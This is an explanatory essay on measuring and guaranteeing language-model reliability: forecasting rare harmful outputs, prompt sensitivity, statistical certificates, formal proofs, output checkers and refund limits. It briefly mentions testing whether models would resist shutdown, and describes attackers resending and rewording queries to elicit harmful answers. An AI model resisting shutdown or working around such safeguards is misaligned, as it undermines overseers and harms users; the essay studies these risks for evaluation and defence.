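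Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, resist being shut down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 different system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance. The average error for single questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half that of the simpler method. When the researchers averaged results over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

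These results make the forecasts useful for deciding where to look next, but the forecasts are weaker evidence that a failure is rarer than some limit, especially for deployments much larger than those tested.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The 900 queries in the headline result aren't directly comparable to the three million tests in the rule-of-three example, because the two numbers measure different things. If the harmful answer is one fixed sentence, software can calculate its elicitation probability directly from the model's token probabilities. If the harmful answer can take many forms, the tester has to sample, and a query with a one-in-a-million elicitation probability produces one such answer in about a million samples, on average.

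Several follow-up papers address this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers steer a model towards harmful answers so that these appear often, then weight each answer to correct for the steering. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different sampling method, but its experiments concern the readability of stories from a small model, not safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

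Better measurements would make the ten points on the line more accurate, but they wouldn't show that the line stays straight beyond those points or that future queries will resemble the test queries.

### When customers' prompts differ from the test prompts

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure for ordinary software applies to only one environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another.

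Prompt sensitivity makes it harder to build a test sample that represents real use, because the test messages have to match real ones in wording and format as well as in topic. Suppose a shop's customer service model issues a wrong refund in one conversation in 1,000 when the message is full of typing errors, and in one in a million otherwise. If 1% of the test messages have many errors, the overall rate of wrong refunds in the test is about 1 in 90,000. If the shop then adds a mobile app and the share of such messages rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 1 in 5,000, even though the model and the customers' requests haven't changed.

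In the experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues used two sets of instructions for the model that wrote the queries. They included the second set, which required each query to contain the original question, because it made harmful answers harder to obtain. A forecast based on queries from one set could therefore be wrong for the other, even though both sets cover the same topics.

A shop can reduce this problem by drawing test messages from real conversations, with their typing errors left in. It can also apply the rule of three separately to different groups, such as messages with many errors or messages in a second language. If the limit holds in each group, it still holds when the mix of groups changes. But with ten groups, a limit of one in 100,000 for each would take three million conversations without a failure, instead of 300,000. The shop must also think of the right groups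 in advance. A change to the system prompt is harder to handle, because it alters every prompt the model receives.

### Attackers and isolated failures

Attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers. In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the model that wrote the queries wasn't given the answers, so it couldn't adjust its wording based on what worked. If a query has a 0.5% chance of eliciting a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it 200 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An attacker can also reword the query that came closest to working, which shifts the distribution of queries towards those that cause failures.

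Testers can search for failures in the same way, but Jones and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate a failure rate from the results. A search may find a prompt that causes a failure but that no user would send, or miss a common one because it tried the wrong kind of change.

A forecast also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the sampled messages. Suppose one customer message in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model issue a refund. A random test of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of containing no such message, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect the failure. Prompt sensitivity makes such isolated failures more plausible, because a message can have a much higher elicitation probability than others that mean the same thing.

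Even without isolated failures, small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the forecast the further we extrapolate. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the elicitation probability by 2/3, from −6 to −4 and then to −2.67. If we extend the line, we would expect one query in about 2.4 billion to have at least a 50% chance of producing the behaviour. With a multiplier of 0.6, it would be one in about 120 million, and with 0.7, one in about 18 billion. A test set of 1,000 queries would hardly be enough to distinguish between these multipliers.

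Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But Butler and Finelli warned that a model of software failures can fit well at observable failure rates and still be wrong at much lower ones, where no feasible experiment would reveal the error. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, so their results don't show whether the forecasts would hold on one a million times larger.

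### After the model changes

Both methods apply only to the model and settings that were tested. Developers often update a model because a test found a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible increase in the failure rate has no upper limit. Developers can be confident that a repair did no harm only after the new version has run for a long time without failures.

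If the developer trained the model on the prompts that failed, passing them afterward is little evidence that the model will handle other prompts, so the new version needs to be tested on a fresh random sample. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one if the change was small, but it is hard to say which changes are small when one round of training adjusts billions of numbers.

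Deploying the model can provide some of the missing evidence. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which also makes it less vulnerable to changes in what people ask. A shop could release its model in stages, adding customers only as conversations without failures accumulate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage as large as all previous testing and use combined still has a 50% chance of containing the first failure, so the shop would need a way to detect that failure and reverse the refund.

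## Verifying a range of prompts, or each output, instead of the average

A benchmark score from one prompt supports only a claim about that prompt. To support a stronger claim, testers can sample many prompts, estimate statistical bounds on the failure rate, prove that the model has a certain property, or check each output before anyone uses it. Stronger claims usually cover narrower properties.

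### Scoring a model on many prompts

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat a benchmark score as a quantity that varies with the prompt. They want the mean and variance of a model's scores over every meaning-preserving version of the benchmark. Nobody can list all the versions, so the tester draws a random sample of them. The evaluation is reliable if, for both the mean and the variance,

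P(|value in the sample − value over all versions| > ε) < δ

Lior and colleagues suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, which means the sample's mean score must be within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.

To find out how many versions this takes, the tester runs a reference model on 100 random versions and treats those as the full set. The tester then draws smaller samples from the 100, finds the smallest size at which they nearly always come within ε of the full result, and uses that size for the other models. The number needed depends on how much scores vary between versions. By the usual normal approximation, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point requires about 3 versions, 3 points about 25, and 5 points about 68.

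Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. Scores varied with the prompt on all three benchmarks, and the models' ranges often overlapped, so a company could pick a prompt that favoured its own model. The number of prompt versions needed differed between models and between benchmarks. Llama 3.1-8B needed at least as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests that testers can use a cheap model to choose the sample size. Testing the five models cost about $700 in fees.

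Some of the variation has other causes. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, so random draws added to its spread. On SimpleQA, each version used a different 1,000 of about 4,000 questions. For a model with 40% accuracy, that alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Overlapping ranges don't show that two models are equally good, because one could score higher on every prompt while both scores rise and fall together. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would show whether one does.

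The suggested tolerance of 0.01 is also too loose for the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points is a variance of 0.0025. An estimate of zero would be within the tolerance, so a sample could pass the test and miss the spread entirely. A tester who cares about the spread should set a separate tolerance for the standard deviation.

The spread matters because the mean and the best score can each mislead. Suppose one model scores 80% with every wording, and another scores 90% with half the wordings and 70% with the rest. Both average 80%, but the second has a higher best score. A company that writes the whole prompt can choose a wording that gets 90%, provided it confirms the result on fresh questions. If customers write the prompts, the company can't choose the wording and may prefer the steadier model. The best score, like the worst, also depends on how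 many prompts the testers try.

The tester decides which versions of a prompt to include. On the multiple-choice tests, Lior and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and the characters separating them, but did not include typing errors. They treated all versions as equally likely. An evaluation that meets their definition of reliable is therefore reliable only for the changes it includes, and a developer could still meet the definition after leaving out the changes that hurt its model.

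### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, replace the estimate with a certificate, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a model answers a random prompt correctly. The tester first writes a specification, a program that generates random prompts of a certain kind. The model answers n of them and gets k right. The Clopper–Pearson method then finds the lower limit L and the upper limit U from

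P(k or more correct answers, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer correct answers, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

Together these give at least 95% confidence. For example, if a model gets 170 of 250 prompts right, the limits are about 62% and 74%.

Chaudhary and colleagues built their prompts from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. For the general-knowledge prompts, a program starts from one entity, follows up to four links and asks which entity is at the end. The prompt includes passages about the entities along the way, and the model picks its answer from several options. The program also varies the names of the entities and relations. In the noisy version, it shuffles the passages and adds irrelevant ones.

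| Model | Accuracy on fixed questions without noise | Certified range without noise | Certified range with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81% | 72–83% | 43–56% |
| Phi-3 14B | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% |

Each certificate used 250 prompts and has 95% confidence. The ranges in the table average the limits of 50 certificates, one for each starting entity.

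A fixed test without noise would have put GPT-4o at 88% and would not have shown the lower range. But some of the fall has little to do with prompt sensitivity. In the noisy version, the wrong options came mainly from the irrelevant passages, which made those options more plausible. The program was also more likely to select irrelevant passages about things close to the answer.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such specifications. One of its certificates shows, with high confidence, that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, has at most a 10% chance of responding safely in driving scenes with a right turn in rainy weather. Certificates can also cover whole conversations. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) certifies the risk that a model gives a catastrophic answer at some point in a series of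 related harmful questions. For the worst model, the certified lower bound on this risk was as high as 70%.

Certifying that a model is dangerous takes far fewer samples than certifying that it is very safe. A model that answers all 250 prompts correctly gets a lower limit of only 98.5% because, as with the rule of three, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Chaudhary and colleagues took 10 to 20 minutes to produce each 250-prompt certificate. At that speed, the 300,000 failure-free tests the shop needs for its refund claim would take 200 to 400 hours, although it could run many of them at once.

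A high probability of safety is harder to certify for longer conversations. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes this exponential decline in the lower bound and derives tighter bounds by grouping similar conversation states.

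The 2024 certificates paper says its result covers "any prompt" from the distribution, meaning a prompt drawn at random rather than every prompt. The certificate doesn't identify which prompts fail, and it doesn't apply to a different mix of prompts or to an attacker who picks the worst one.

A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the program or judge that marks the answers. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) put random strings of tokens before pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's gender, and used a program to detect biased differences in the answers. For Vicuna-7B, the lower and upper limits on the probability of an unbiased result averaged 93% and 100%, with 50 samples per certificate. But the program matched people's judgements of bias in only 76% of cases, so the limits apply to bias as the program measures it and may not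 hold for bias as people see it.

More samples would narrow the range without correcting this error. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) similarly notes that the bias of LLM judges is hard to estimate without correct labels. A tester therefore needs some human marking even if the certificate is automatic.

### Proofs about the model

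A proof could cover every prompt in a set, including the worst one. Many verifiers for neural networks work through the layers in order and calculate the range of values that each internal number can take across all permitted inputs. If one answer's lowest possible score is above every other answer's highest, the network gives that answer for all those inputs.

The calculated ranges can be much wider than the real ones. Suppose two internal numbers both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A verifier that records only the range of each number, and not the fact that they are equal, calculates a range from −1 to 1. If every layer doubled the width in this way, 30 layers would make the range about a billion times too wide, and the verifier couldn't rule out any answer. Better methods keep track of how the numbers are related,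 but they need more computation.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that these methods don't work for modern language models because they don't scale, lose too much precision, and need access to parameters that many companies keep secret. Earlier proofs mostly concerned what the paper calls toy specifications, for example that a network's output stays the same when someone swaps words from a fixed list. Chaudhary and colleagues know of no formal method for certifying whole language model systems other than random sampling.

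Proofs about a single prompt are more practical, even for a model with billions of parameters. Suppose a verifier follows the most probable continuations of a prompt and adds up their probabilities. If continuations with a total probability of 20% reveal an email address, others totaling 70% don't, and the remaining 10% are unexplored, then the elicitation probability must be between 20% and 30%. This proof covers every possible random draw, so it doesn't need a statistical confidence level.

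*Lumos* combines Beaver, a verifier for single prompts, with random sampling of prompts. It reports with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts tested. The result for each prompt is certain, but the result for the whole distribution is still statistical because it relies on a sample. Rewording a prompt requires a new calculation.

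Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need a formal definition of the prompts it should cover. This is fairly easy for images, because a tester can allow each pixel to change by a small amount. Text has no comparable measure of a small change. "Refunds are now available" and "Refunds are not available" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Two sentences with the same meaning may also share no words at all.

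A list of permitted synonyms defines a precise set of prompts, but not necessarily the right set. If each word in a 20-word message has four synonyms, the list allows about 95 trillion versions. Some of these will change the meaning, as the rewording of "Hierarchy of needs" did, and the list leaves out every paraphrase with a different sentence structure. Measuring distance in the model's hidden states doesn't solve the problem either, since Liu and Chu found that prompts with the same meaning can be far apart.

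Whether a change matters can also depend on the question. Replacing "woman" with "man" shouldn't affect advice about becoming an accountant. In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, because the best answer may reasonably differ between women and men. A person had to make that judgement before the calculation started. A tester could ask a language model to decide which prompts mean the same thing, but the proof would then depend on that model's unproven answers.

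### Checking each output

For some tasks, a separate program can verify each output, so nobody needs to verify the model. Mathematical proof is the clearest case.

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and runs the same prompt three times:

- In one run, the model uses induction. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)².
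- In another, it writes the sum forwards and backwards and pairs the terms. Each of the n pairs adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n².
- In the last, it checks the first hundred cases and concludes that the rule always holds.

The model writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel accepts the first two proofs and rejects the third. If 30% of the model's attempts are valid, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one valid proof. If rewording the prompt cut that rate to 3%, finding a valid proof would take longer, with the average number of attempts rising from about 3 to 33, but the kernel would still reject every invalid proof.

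The guarantee covers the statement in Lean, which may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a claim about subtraction can be provable even if the original claim is false. The kernel could also contain an error, as Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers implies. But every proof goes through this same small program, so people can concentrate their checking there.

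Software tests are a weaker check, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. The share of accepted programs that are correct therefore still depends on how the prompt is worded. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 20% of its attempts, and the tests wrongly accept 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 attempts, the tests accept 20 correct programs and 4 incorrect ones, so 83% of the accepted programs are correct. If rewording the prompt lowers the model's success rate to 2%, only 29% of the programs accepted by the same tests are correct.

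### Rules on actions and text

A fixed rule can guarantee something about a model's actions for every prompt. The shop's payment system could allow one refund per order, to the original card, for no more than the customer paid. It could also require an employee's approval once the day's refunds reach £2,000. No wording, random draw or attack could then make the model refund more than £2,000 a day without an employee's approval. The shop has to verify only ordinary software, which is much smaller than a language model and has a clear specification.

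The rule doesn't make the model's decisions correct. The model could still refuse a customer who deserves a refund, or pay £2,000 a day to people who don't. The rule also works only if the model can't get around it. If the model can issue vouchers, or edit the record of what a customer paid, the shop needs rules for those actions too. Each rule also means that some legitimate refunds will have to wait for an employee.

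A filter can limit text in a similar way. Suppose the shop trains a small second model on ordinary customer service replies and never shows it the customer's message. The filter blocks any reply that is more than a million times as probable under the main model as under the small one. Whatever the customer writes, the probability that the system outputs a given text is then at most a million times that text's probability under the small model. If all texts with advice on tax fraud have a total probability of 10^−15 under the small model, the system produces one with a probability of at most one in a billion per reply.

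This is a universal claim that allows for prompt sensitivity, but the filter may also block good replies. The small model gives a very low probability to a reply that quotes a long order number, so that reply could look as suspicious as one about tax fraud. Its probabilities measure only how unusual a text is, so a harmful reply in ordinary customer service language could pass.

### Why harmless advice has no proof checker

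The Lean kernel can check a proof because Lean's rules define what counts as a proof, and the proof, the statement and the definitions contain all the information required. No comparable rules determine whether advice is harmless. The same dose of a painkiller may be safe for one reader but dangerous for another who has liver disease or is already taking a second product with the same ingredient, and who may not have mentioned it. A checker would need to know about the reader, the medicine and what the reader is likely to do with the advice.

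Programs can check parts of the problem, such as whether a dose exceeds an official maximum or whether two named medicines interact. These checks are useful, and each supports a precise claim, such as that no reply recommends more than the listed maximum. But a reply can pass both and still lead someone to delay urgent treatment.

Developers usually use an LLM judge for the remaining judgement, but Zhang found that its verdicts can change with the wording of its own instructions. A judge's approval is therefore closer to a passed software test than to a checked proof. The developer has to measure how often the judge approves harmful advice, and measure again if the model or the users change.

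### Guaranteed safe AI and its difficulties

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems' effects on the world. In the proposed design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never occurs.

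For example, a language model might propose which power stations to run tomorrow. The world model would contain the equations for how power flows through the network, and the specification would forbid overloading any line. If the verifier could prove that a plan met the specification, operators could use it. Otherwise they would fall back on a simpler plan they already trusted. Even if the language model proposed a different plan every time someone changed a comma in the prompt, no plan that operators used would overload a line, provided the equations and the data were right.

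The paper compares AI with critical infrastructure and other safety-critical systems, which already have to meet high standards. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence, that their systems are safe. It also argues that AI with safety guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems without them.

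Several general objections to formal verification also apply to the proposal. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a formal description may not match reality. In the electricity example, a proof based on yesterday's map of the network is of little use if a storm has since brought down a line. Seshia and Sadigh warn of a more basic problem, that it may be impossible to say which features of the environment the world model must include. For a chatbot, these would include how millions of people react to what they read.

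In *Lumos*, by contrast, Chaudhary and colleagues hold that some failures are inevitable over such a huge range of prompts, and that statistical certificates from sampling provide "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". They also observe that the properties people want often come from human ethics and are "not inherently formal", which is a problem for any safety specification.

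The disagreement is partly about what to verify. Chaudhary and colleagues discuss verifying the language model's own responses, whereas a verifier that checks each plan needs no proof about the model that wrote it. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out the electricity design, where engineers have good equations and can state what they want to avoid. It is much stronger against a guarantee for open-ended conversation, where nobody has a comparably good world model or specification. Allowing for uncertainty in the world model would help with known gaps, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, but not with effects its designers never thought to include.
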